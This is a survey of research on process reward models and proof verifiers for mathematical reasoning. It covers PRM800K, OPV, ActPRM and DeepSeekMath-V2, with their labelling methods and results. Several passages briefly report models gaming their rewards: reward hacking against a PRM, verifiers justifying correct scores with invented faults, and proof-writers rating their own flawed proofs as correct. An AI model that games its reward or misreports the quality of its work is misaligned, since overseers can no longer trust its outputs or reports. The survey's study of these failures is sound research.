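To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models pretrained with about 200 times less computing power. The large PRM labeled the steps in place of people. It marked a step wrong whenever it gave the negative label a probability above 20%, and it stopped at the first wrong step, as people had done.

OpenAI's researchers trained small reward models on the same solutions, labeled in different ways. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every dataset size they tried, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Outcome labels from the large PRM worked better than labels from checking the final answer, because the PRM could reject solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. This experiment is stronger evidence for process supervision than the main comparison, though its labels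 came from a model.

The second test compared ways of choosing which solutions to label. A small PRM, the selector, was trained on one solution to each problem and then scored 1,000 more per problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the wrong answers it rated most convincing. The other 20% were the most convincing of the remaining solutions, right or wrong, which kept the data from becoming too one-sided. The baseline used solutions drawn uniformly at random.

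Lightman and colleagues plotted accuracy against the amount of labelled data and fitted a line to each series. By comparing the slopes, they estimated that selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform labelling, so 100 selected solutions would give about the same accuracy as 260 random ones. The result for the largest selected set fell slightly below its line, perhaps because choosing 200 of 1,000 candidates is not very selective. Lightman described the accuracy itself as "a little bit better, but not a lot better".

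The estimate doesn't show that 800,000 human labels were as useful as two million. A large PRM may easily spot a mistake that a small selector misses, but a mistake that convinces a strong PRM may also convince a person. The simulated labeller was also trained on data collected with much the same rule. The estimate is based on the number of solutions rather than labelling time.

The simulation also did not show that retraining the selector between rounds of selection helps. When Lightman and colleagues tried this, using all the labels gathered so far, the process was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better than those trained with a single selection. Yet they had retrained the PRM between rounds throughout phase 2 of the human collection. They still expected some form of retraining to help, but said they had no concrete evidence for it.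 The 2.6-fold estimate therefore supports choosing solutions once with a fixed selector, and it is unknown whether ten rounds of retraining improved PRM800K.

### Does rewarding steps make a model safer?

Lightman and colleagues also made a safety argument for process supervision. If training rewards only right answers, a model can learn reasoning that people would reject or can't follow, and in the worst case it learns to exploit the reward. Training on step labels rewards reasoning that people have approved. OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), described the result as a chain of thought "endorsed by humans".

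Safer methods sometimes make a system less capable, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Because the PRM selected more correct answers than the ORM, Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics. If that held in other fields, developers would have a commercial reason to choose the safer method.

The experiment tested only part of this argument. It showed that step labels improve the choice of answers, but nobody trained the generator with the PRM's scores to see whether it would reason more honestly or readably. A LessWrong forum user who shared the announcement, in a post also titled *improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, objected that the results were about capability and supported the safety claim only by analogy.

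Later work on training with answer checks gives the argument some support. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason from rewards for correct answers and for following a required format. Its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the second, R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

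But rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't necessarily teach it bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) tested this kind of training, called RLVR, using CoT-Pass@K, which gives a model $K$ attempts and counts a success only if at least one has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. RLVR improved this measure for every value of $K$ tested, up to 1,024. The researchers acknowledged that checking so much reasoning by hand is difficult, especially on hard mathematics.

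A PRM's scores can also differ from a person's judgment. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to maximize an expression in four variables. The model assumed without justification that all four were equal, then worked neatly to a wrong answer. A PRM gave the solution an overall score of 0.736 because the individual steps looked sound. Training that rewards such scores directly can make fluent but wrong solutions more common.

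### The move to answer checks

By 2025, DeepSeek had trained R1 on mathematics, code and logic without any PRM. The developers had tried one and gave several reasons for dropping it. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. Models could not label steps reliably enough, and human labeling would not scale. Using a PRM also led to reward hacking, and retraining it to prevent this would have used more computing power and complicated training.

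R1 answered 97.3% of the same 500 MATH problems correctly on a single attempt. The GPT-4 generator had needed up to 1,860 attempts and a PRM to reach 78.2%. The two systems started from different base models, so the gap doesn't measure the value of answer checks alone. But R1's score shows that a model could become very good at these problems without step labels. DeepSeek's developers still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

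Some researchers have since tried to combine the two signals. *VeriGate* (2026) treats the main problem as how to add step rewards without losing the reliability of answer checks. For each problem, Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtracted the average PRM score of the wrong solutions from each wrong solution's score. In the example above, the average was 0.643, so the bonus fell from 0.736 to 0.093. The bonuses for wrong solutions then averaged zero, but training could still favour the better ones.

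With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 74.9% on the 500 MATH problems, compared with 69.7% when trained with answer checks alone. It also needed only 8 attempts per training problem instead of 16. The PRM had learned from machine-made labels, so the result supports step rewards but doesn't show that people need to label the steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step rewards can also make training less stable and reasoning needlessly long unless something constrains the whole solution.

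### Are human step labels still worth buying?

The best evidence for PRM800K's labels comes from a test of how well PRMs find errors. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs at Alibaba on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench, where a PRM must identify the first wrong step in a solution or judge that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, so a PRM can't score well by approving everything. A PRM trained on about 264,000 samples from PRM800K scored 56.5, compared with 46.5 and 40.1 for PRMs trained on two kinds of machine label for 860,000 samples.

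However, the human labels did not help in choosing between answers. When the PRM trained on them picked the best of eight solutions, average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 64.9%, slightly below the 66.2% from a majority vote. One reason is that this test gives full credit for a correct answer with flawed steps, so a PRM gains nothing by rightly giving such a solution a low score. The result may also differ from OpenAI's because the PRM had only eight solutions to choose from, and they came from a generator unlike the one whose solutions people had labelled.

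In theory, outcome labels can replace step labels at a limited cost in data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from total scores is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The proof assumes that the data cover the steps a newly trained model would take. With $n$ scored solutions of $H$ steps each, their bound on the extra error from having only total scores grows as

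$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

leaving out a logarithmic term. Here $C$ is larger when the data cover those steps poorly. If $C$ stays the same, keeping this bound constant while doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many solutions. That would be a large increase if people had to judge every solution, but matters much less when a program can check the answers.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that outcome labels can work well in practice. Their model reasons about a solution, labels each step and then judges whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only that last judgement. Checking the steps carefully makes the model more likely to judge the solution correctly, so the step labels improve too. After training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, a 4-billion-parameter model reached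 an F1 of 85.2 on ProcessBench.

That is far above the 56.5 for the PRM trained on PRM800K, but the base models differ. Fan and colleagues' model already scored 60.3 before this training, so a fairer estimate of the gain from the outcome labels is about 25 points. On tasks where an agent uses tools over several turns, accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Their analysis predicts weaker results wherever correct steps do not largely determine the outcome, because a model can then judge the outcome well without learning much about the steps.

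## Experts check the solutions a verifier is unsure about

OpenAI's rule for choosing PRM800K solutions worked only for problems with an answer key. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, avoided the need for a key by running a verifier several times on the same solution and sending the solution to human experts when the runs disagreed about where it first went wrong.

The work comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the name stands for "outcome-based process verifier". Experts annotated more than 40,000 solutions over three stages of labelling and retraining. The resulting 32-billion-parameter verifier scored higher than much larger models on the team's own benchmark.

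### Shortening the argument first

Reasoning models write long chains of thought full of abandoned attempts, repeated calculations and reversals. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find the errors in one such chain. Several complained that it was too long and had no summary. Four could not connect premises to conclusions where the model had corrected itself or branched off. A person marking steps also has to decide whether a mistake counts if the model takes it back fifty lines later.

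People can still read the whole chain. For the dataset in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), annotators judged whether each section of a chain was correct and useful, and whether the model had changed strategy there. An automatic check first picked out chains likely to contain errors, so people spent less time on sound ones.

Wu and colleagues instead shortened the chains by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite each one as a linear sequence of steps. It kept the calculations, enumerations and case analyses that led to the result and dropped everything the solver had tried and abandoned. Reasoning models already write their own summaries after they finish thinking, but those left out crucial steps, and changing the prompt didn't fix this. The rewritten solutions in the team's benchmark average about seven steps. Both the verifier and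 the experts had to identify the first faulty step in this rewritten version.

The experts' verdicts then depend on the summary being faithful. If the summariser skips a step, a sound argument looks broken. In a later check of 50 solutions that the verifier had flagged, two were correct, but the solver's own summary had introduced a gap. The prompt told the summariser to add nothing, but if it did fill a gap, a broken argument would look sound. That error is harder to catch, because experts reading a tidy seven-step solution have no reason to suspect that the original was worse.

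### One round of labelling

The pool drew on about a million problems, from school exercises to undergraduate mathematics and competition proofs. Wu and colleagues excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions, which a model can get right by guessing. They sampled 8 to 12 solutions to each problem from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models.

In each round, the current verifier checks every solution $N$ times. Each run identifies the first faulty step or finds none. The consistency score is the share of runs that agree with the most common verdict. This is vote agreement computed on the position of the first error instead of the final answer.

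Suppose the verifier judges a seven-step solution eight times. It places the first error at step 4 in three runs, at step 6 in two and at step 2 in one, and finds no error in the other two. The most common answer appears in three of the eight runs, so the score is 0.375. Wu and colleagues set the threshold for labelling at 0.25 in the first stage and 0.5 in the second, so this solution would go to experts only in the second. They raised the threshold to catch subtler errors as the verifier improved.

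The score depends on how many verdicts are possible. A three-step solution allows only four, so the most common verdict always gets at least a quarter of the runs, and the first-stage threshold could never select that solution. Nearly all the benchmark solutions have more than three steps, but the rule is still more likely to select long ones. The score also doesn't distinguish disagreement about whether a solution has an error from disagreement about where the error is. If eight runs each find an error at a different step, the score is very low even though every run marks the solution as wrong.

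A third weakness, shared by all vote-based rules, is that the verifier can be consistently wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore used only 80% of the labels on low-scoring solutions. They used the other 20% on a random sample of the solutions on which the runs agreed, so that experts could correct some of the confident errors.

Three experts then read each solution independently. Unlike the PRM800K labellers, they had a reference solution. Each wrote a brief explanation and gave the number of the first faulty step, ignoring any flaw that two or three sentences could fix. A label counted only if all three experts found the solution correct, or if at least two placed the first error within a two-step window. At three readings each, 40,000 labelled solutions took at least 120,000 expert readings, not counting those of solutions on which the experts disagreed.

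Requiring experts to agree is expensive, but uncertainty sampling makes some such precaution sensible. Cases a verifier is unsure about may also be hard for people to label, and *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) compares uncertainty sampling with random sampling under that kind of label noise. If the verifier's runs disagree because a solution is borderline, the experts will probably disagree too, and the agreement rule will discard the label. The rule thus removes some of the aleatoric uncertainty that the consistency score lets in, but only after the experts have read the solutions.

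### From a step number to a better verifier

Experts label a solution with a step number and a short reason, but the verifier has to write a long check that covers every step. Because the verifier can't learn to write these checks by imitating the labels, Wu and colleagues used the labels as a filter. For each labelled solution, they sampled many checks from the current verifier and kept those where it identified the same step as the experts. They fine-tuned the verifier on the checks they kept, more than 80,000 by the end.

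Some of the checks came from other strong models in the R1 and Qwen families, so the verifier learned from those models as well as from people. A check can also pass the filter by naming the right step for the wrong reason, just as a solution can reach the right answer by a bad argument.

Reinforcement learning came last. The reward compares the step $\hat\ell$ that the verifier names with the step $\ell^*$ that the experts named:

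$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the verdict on the whole solution is wrong,}\\ \lambda^{|\hat\ell-\ell^*|} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Take $\lambda=0.5$ for illustration, and suppose the experts found the first error at step 4. A verifier that names step 4 earns 1. Naming step 5 is a near miss and earns $0.5^1=0.5$, while naming step 8 earns $0.5^4\approx0.06$. Passing the solution as correct earns −1, and so does finding an error in a solution that the experts approved.

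The verifier rarely identifies the exact step in a long solution, so rewarding only exact matches would give it almost no signal. The graded reward gives partial credit for coming close and keeps the heavy penalty for the most important mistake, a wrong verdict on the whole solution. At this stage, the researchers left out cases so ambiguous that they challenged the experts, as well as cases with obvious errors.

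### Results by stage

Wu and colleagues set aside about 2,200 of the annotated solutions as a test set, OPV-Bench. The table shows results, in percent, for models that had no reference solution and took a majority vote over eight runs. The first two columns score only whether the verifier correctly judged that a solution contained an error. The third also requires the verifier to identify the exact step containing the error.

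| Verifier | Accuracy | F1 | F1, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) | 69.4 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| After stage 1 | 69.8 | 75.4 | 70.3 |
| After stage 2 | 77.6 | 79.0 | 70.3 |
| Final OPV | 83.1 | 83.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 75.2 | 76.3 | 67.3 |

F1 combines the share of approved solutions that are correct (precision) with the share of correct solutions that the verifier approves (recall). About half of the test solutions are correct, so a verifier that approved everything would score about 67.5. Compared with that, Qwen3-Max-Preview's 76.3 is a weak result, and OPV's lead of 6.8 points is more impressive than it first looks. But OPV's starting model already scored within a point of Qwen3-Max-Preview.

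The first stage did not clearly improve anything. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points, while both F1 scores fell slightly. When the models did have a reference solution, the stage 1 verifier scored an F1 of 80.2, below the starting model's 81.7. One possible reason is that the strict first threshold picked only the solutions the verifier was least sure about, but the experiment doesn't test this. The second stage made the verifier better at detecting that a solution contained an error, but not at finding the exact step.

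The last stage combined new labels with reinforcement learning. An appendix helps separate their effects by reporting the third-stage verifier's results before reinforcement learning at three levels of difficulty. Pooling these results gives an F1 of about 79.5 and an accuracy of about 80%. Nearly all of the last stage's gain in F1 therefore came with reinforcement learning, as did about half of its gain in accuracy. Reinforcement learning also used the experts' labels, so this comparison is between ways of using labels the team already had.

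The training also made the verifier stricter. On undergraduate problems, the starting model approved 89% of the correct solutions, but only 61% of the solutions it approved were correct. For the final OPV, those figures were 72.5% and 80%, so it approves far fewer wrong solutions but rejects more than a quarter of the correct ones. The loop helped least on the hardest material, raising F1 from 72.3 to 76.0 on undergraduate problems, compared with 78.5 to 90.8 on high-school competition problems.

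OPV-Bench may somewhat overstate OPV's advantage. The team annotated the test solutions through the same process as the training data, with the same conventions about which flaws to tolerate. If the team selected many of them because earlier versions of the verifier were unsure about them, the starting model would also score lower than on an ordinary sample. On ProcessBench, which other researchers labelled, the final verifier's F1 for detecting any error was 93.8, compared with 91.1 for the starting model, 94.2 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 94.1 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. OPV was further behind at naming the exact step, scoring 76.8 to gpt-oss-120b's 80.3. The loop brought a 32-billion-parameter model level with much larger ones at detecting errors on ProcessBench, which is still a good result, but OPV has a clear lead only on the team's own benchmark.

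### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

A verifier that reads the steps can check data that people have filtered only by final answer. Wu and colleagues ran OPV eight times on each of 674,000 mathematical entries in AM-DeepSeek-R1-0528-Distilled, a widely used set of model-written solutions. They flagged an entry if at least six of the eight runs reported an error, which caught 53,700 of them. People then checked 50 flagged entries and upheld 44, or 88%. The estimate is therefore

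$$\frac{53.7}{674}\times0.88\approx7.0\%.$$

With only 50 checks, the 88% confirmation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%, which would put the estimated share of flawed entries between about 6% and 7.5%. The true share is probably higher, because the calculation counts only errors that OPV found. Of the 44 confirmed cases, 24 had logical errors, in 19 the model had altered the problem or added a condition, and one was not a mathematics problem.

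One flagged solution shows how fine the judgement can be. The task was to minimise an expression in three positive numbers with $a+b\le c$. The solution assumed $a=b$ because swapping the two leaves the problem unchanged, and it reached the correct minimum of 297/8. Symmetry alone does not prove that the minimum occurs when $a=b$, and the solution later only asserted that other cases give larger values. OPV marked the step that assumed $a=b$ as wrong. A strict examiner would agree, but a lenient one might accept the flaw.

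### Using the verifier to pick and improve answers

The most quoted result is on AIME 2025, an American competition with 30 short-answer problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model OPV started from, got 55.2% right with a single attempt and 73.3% with OPV's help. For the higher score, the solver wrote 64 solutions to each problem and OPV checked each solution 64 times, a total of 4,096 checks per problem. Each solution's vote counted in proportion to the share of checks it passed.

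Most of the rise came from an ordinary majority vote among the 64 solutions, which needs no verifier. Voting added roughly 11 points, reaching about 66.6%, and OPV added the remaining 6.7, equivalent to two problems out of 30. Stronger solvers had less room to improve. With eight solutions per problem, OPV's weighting raised gpt-oss-120b from 93.3% under majority voting to 96.7%, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 from 88.3% to 90.8%.

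These tests were not used to train the solver, but a second team at the laboratory, with several of the same people, did use OPV to train one (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Long-horizon Reasoning Agent for Olympiad-Level Mathematical Problem Solving*). Their agent works on a problem over many rounds and stores the lemmas it has established. At the end, OPV identifies gaps in the proof and the agent revises it. Adding this step raised the agent's score on a Chinese high-school competition from 203.0 to 215.2 out of 260, and its AIME 2025 accuracy from 93.3% to 94.0%. Reinforcement learning that used OPV's verdicts in the reward then raised the scores to 232.4 and 96.6%.

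Gao and colleagues did not fully trust those verdicts, because they found that a solution can pass some checks by luck or because it looks plausible. They ran four checks and based the reward on how likely the solution was to be better than one that had failed all four. Their training method also rewarded useful lemmas, so the last gain cannot be attributed to OPV alone. The agent was officially entered in the 2025 Chinese Mathematics Olympiad, where human graders gave it 102 out of 126, above the gold-medal threshold of 78. For each problem, it ran 256 searches in parallel and put candidate proofs through 24 rounds of revision with OPV.

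Other evidence suggests that better verifiers provide better training signals. *PRIME*, a benchmark of 2,530 college-level problems in mathematics and engineering, tests whether verifiers can detect faulty derivations. Current verifiers often miss them. A verifier's accuracy on PRIME correlated closely with how well reinforcement learning worked when that verifier supplied the reward. For one 14-billion-parameter model, training with rewards that took the derivation into account raised the AIME 2025 score by 9.12 points over training with rewards that checked only the answer.

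### Did choosing the solutions help?

None of this shows that the consistency rule was worth using. *OPV* doesn't include a baseline that selects solutions at random, either in its main results or in its appendix. Each stage had more labels than the one before, so the gain from selection can't be separated from the gain from more labels. The checks borrowed from other models and the switch to reinforcement learning make the effect of selection even harder to isolate. With three experts per solution, a second full collection would have been very costly, but a comparison on a few thousand solutions would have been quite informative.

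*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did run that control, with a model as the annotator. Its method, ActPRM, trains a process reward model with several output heads on one shared network. Each head estimates whether a step is correct, so a single pass through the network gives a small ensemble of estimates with little extra computation, whereas OPV has to write out a complete check for every vote.

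ActPRM counts a step as uncertain if the heads' average probability for the more likely label is below 0.95, which indicates low confidence, or if the standard deviation across heads is above 0.005, which indicates disagreement. For example, if the heads average 0.97 on a step with a standard deviation of 0.002, the step gives no reason to request a label. If the standard deviation is 0.02, it does, even though the average is the same. A step on which every head gives 0.5 also qualifies, because the average is below 0.95. ActPRM therefore doesn't try to avoid cases that may be inherently ambiguous, and it relies on the annotator to settle them.

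The annotator was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. With half of the labels, ActPRM reached an F1 of 0.673 on ProcessBench, which matched training on the whole labelled pool and beat random selection with the same number of labels by 3.3%. Its best score, 0.680, came with 62.5% of the labels. Duan and colleagues then applied the filter to 1.06 million solutions and kept 563,030.

This is decent evidence that selecting by uncertainty can help a process reward model, but it also weakens larger claims. Halving the number of labels is a useful reduction, but the lead over random selection is only 3.3%, so randomly chosen labels provide most of the benefit.

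It is less clear that the saving would carry over to OPV's experts. Unlike experts, a model can label a million solutions without fatigue, and hard cases don't require a panel of three. But its labels may be poor on difficult material. When Wu and colleagues tested QwQ-32B on OPV-Bench without reference solutions, it scored an F1 of 74.2, slightly below the model that OPV started from, so its labels would have done little to improve that model.

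ActPRM also measures disagreement among heads, whereas OPV measures a verifier's disagreement with itself over repeated runs. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) compares a selection rule of the second kind with random selection, though in a model that solves problems instead of checking them. The researchers revealed stored answers to 29.3% of the training problems and used the model's majority answer for the rest. Revealing answers to the problems on which the model's answers agreed least gave an average of 47.0% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for problems chosen at random. On general reasoning benchmarks, it scored 59.7%, compared with 60.4% for random selection.

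A verifier may also need fewer labels than either project collected. *Process Reward Models That Think* describes ThinkPRM, which, like OPV, writes out its reasoning before judging each step. Trained on about 8,000 step labels, 1% of those in PRM800K, it outperformed verifiers that output only a score on several benchmarks. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which covers problems with images, used a rule to select a tenth of the training data. Training on that tenth worked as well as training on all the data and beat training on a random tenth by a relative 4.1%. The rule uses the labels to make its selection, so it saves computing time but not annotation. ThinkPRM reduces the number of labels needed through the kind of verifier it uses, without a rule for finding uncertain cases.

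## Handing proof grading from experts to machines: DeepSeekMath-V2

The OPV team paid experts for new labels at every stage. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company that made R1, describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary prose and also grades them. Mathematicians scored the first proofs, and those scores were used to train a verifier. In the last two rounds of training, however, repeated machine checks replaced the mathematicians.

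A proof problem usually states its conclusion. If the task is to prove that a certain sum is always even, every attempt ends by stating that the sum is even, whether or not the argument works, so checking the final answer doesn't show whether the proof is valid. Training on answer checks also had not prepared models to judge the argument itself. Shao and colleagues report that such models often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws.

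### Expert scores train a verifier

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first drafts were short and full of errors. The team then drew proofs at random from a range of topics, and mathematicians gave each one of three scores:

- **1** for a complete and rigorous proof with every step justified
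- **0.5** for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details
- **0** for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

A proof that cited a published result also had to prove that result. This first stage was ordinary labelling rather than active learning, because the proofs were not ranked by uncertainty to choose which ones to label. Shao and colleagues don't say how many proofs the mathematicians scored.

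The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists the faults it finds and gives a score. If the experts' score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward is

$$1-|s'-s|,$$

provided the response follows the required format. For a proof that the experts scored 0, a verifier earns 1 for answering 0, 0.5 for answering 0.5 and nothing for answering 1.

### Right scores, invented faults

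This reward doesn't depend on the faults the verifier lists. A verifier can give a bad proof the correct score of 0, justify it with a fault that doesn't exist, and still earn full reward. Such a critique would mislead a person or model trying to repair the proof.

Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade each critique 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the faults it described were real and justified the verifier's score. They used these grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's critiques. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so the verifier got no reward for a correct score if its critique was graded 0.

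On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier both measured that quality and supplied the training reward, so the increase shows that the verifier learned to write critiques the meta-verifier rates highly. We don't know whether mathematicians would have seen as large an improvement.

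A later experiment gives some independent support. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, trained a verifier on university-level proofs annotated by experts. It caught 67.3% of flawed proofs in a held-out set when they rewarded only the verdict, and 72.1% when they also rewarded critiques that agreed with the experts' analysis. The set had only 94 proofs, so the difference amounts to only a few proofs.

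DeepSeek used the same idea to make the proof-writing model assess itself. Without special training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The reward gave 76% of the weight to the proof's score and 24% to an accurate self-assessment. A worthless proof earns 0 if the model calls it correct and 0.24 if the model describes the faults accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model still earns the most by fixing the faults before it answers.

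### Labelling without people

As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labels to keep up. At first, the researchers ran the verifier several times on each proof and gave its findings to human graders, who could review a reported fault faster than they could search for one. They then automated the review as well:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
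2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verification step runs $m$ checks. The analysis stands if most of them confirm it.
3. The system takes the lowest score that any analysis gave. If at least $k$ analyses with that score stand, the proof receives that score.
4. If no reported fault stands, the proof receives a 1.
5. The system discards any other proof or sends it to experts.

The paper doesn't give the values of $n$, $m$ and $k$. Suppose $n=8$ and $k=2$, and that three analyses score a proof 0 while five score it 1. If the checks confirm at least two of the three critical analyses, the label is 0. If they confirm none, the label is 1. If they confirm exactly one, there isn't enough evidence for either label, and the proof is left over.

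Step 5 works like a selection rule when it sends experts the proofs that the machines can't settle. Discarding those proofs instead takes no human effort, but it removes many borderline cases from the training data.

Shao and colleagues give only one sentence of evidence that the automatic labels were accurate, reporting that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks. They give no sample size or rate of agreement, and they don't compare the result with a verifier that continued to train on human labels.

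*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) sets out a fuller test for a verifier that reviews each proof eight times. The researchers fix the verifier's prompts and outputs before they look at any human label. They measure how often people reject proofs the verifier accepted and accept proofs it rejected. They also report how people's verdicts vary with the number of reviews that found an error. For DeepSeek's method, the rate of wrongly accepted proofs matters most, since a flawed proof labelled 1 trains the next verifier to approve the flaw.

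### What eight checks can catch

Repeating a check helps because one analysis often misses a flaw that another finds. Suppose a single analysis catches a particular flaw 30% of the time. If eight analyses are independent, the probability that at least one catches it is

$$1-0.7^8\approx0.94.$$

A majority vote would do much worse, because at least five of the eight analyses would have to catch the flaw, which happens only about 6% of the time. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that majority voting barely changed how well a model graded olympiad proofs. Rejecting a proof as soon as any check found an error, which they call pessimistic verification, worked better as they added checks.

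DeepSeek's threshold lies between these two rules. The chance that enough analyses catch the flaw falls from 94% to about 74% with $k=2$ and about 45% with $k=3$. But if even one analysis finds a real fault and the checks confirm it, a proof that misses the threshold goes to the leftovers instead of passing.

Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If an analysis wrongly reports a fault in a correct proof 5% of the time, at least one of eight independent analyses will do so about 34% of the time. If the meta-verification checks reject nine in ten of these false reports, the figure drops to about 4%. The automatic rule therefore depends heavily on how well meta-verification works.

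### Shared blind spots

The 94% figure assumes that the analyses err independently. If they all lack the same piece of mathematical knowledge, eight are no better than one at catching flaws that require it. Suppose every analysis misses the same half of all flaws and has a 60% chance of catching each of the others. A single analysis still catches 30% of flaws on average, but eight together catch only about 50%.

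Results from Kong and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice. Before they added repeated checks, their trained verifier missed 23% of the flawed proofs in the held-out set. When they ran eight checks and accepted a proof only if it passed all of them, the verifier still missed 15%. Eight independent checks, each with a 23% error rate, would have missed almost none.

The verifier's mistakes on valid proofs were just as repetitive. A single check rejected 18.6% of them. If the errors in eight checks had been independent, about 81% of the valid proofs would have been rejected at least once, but only 20.6% were. The set is small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The verifier mostly gives the same verdict each time it checks a given proof, whether or not that verdict is correct.

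Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The usual estimate of how many independent votes $k$ judges provide is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. Here it was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do that less than once. Sentence pairs are far from proofs, and people often disagree about them, so the number itself may not carry over. But it does show that models from different developers can share many of their errors.

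If every analysis misses a flaw, DeepSeek's rule gives the proof a 1, so the proof is never among the leftovers that experts might see. OPV's developers had set aside a fifth of their labels for solutions on which the verifier's judgments agreed. Shao and colleagues describe nothing similar apart from the quality checks. A missed flaw can then pass from one round to the next, a milder form of the collapse that can occur when a model trains on its own answers.

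### Results in 2025, and who graded them

For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
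| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on a fifth | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Experts |
| 91 problems at Chinese league level | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every topic | DeepSeek's verifier |
| IMO shortlist 2024 | Scores rose with repeated revision | DeepSeek's verifier |

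The best human score on that Putnam exam was 90. The last two results in the table deserve less weight, because DeepSeek had trained its model to score well on the same verifier that graded it, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such training.

The expert-graded competitions are also the best evidence for the verifier. Experts judged 20 of the 24 problems in the first three rows fully solved, and the proofs of those problems had passed all 64 checks. For the others, the model usually identified real faults in its own work. This shows that checking a proof many times can pick out good competition proofs, but not how many of the automatic training labels were wrong, since most of those labels were for much less polished proofs. The scores are for the finished model only, so we can't tell how much it gained in the two rounds without human labels.

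These were excellent results in November 2025, but competition proofs are no longer the frontier. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that MathArena, an evaluation platform run mainly from ETH Zurich, has retired its competition benchmarks in favour of research mathematics.

### How well do models grade proofs in 2026?

Models used as graders without special training still pass many bad proofs. In QEDBENCH, where 48 experts graded university-level proofs, the best model grader, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38% of the proofs the experts had failed. Gonzalez and colleagues found the graders most generous in combinatorics. In complex analysis, several were harsher than the experts, who accepted standard steps without the detail the models required. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme made almost no difference.

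Kong and colleagues tested newer models on 888 proofs. In the last column, a flawed proof counts as caught only if the model's explanation also matched the experts' analysis. All figures are percentages.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs caught | Caught for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
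| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

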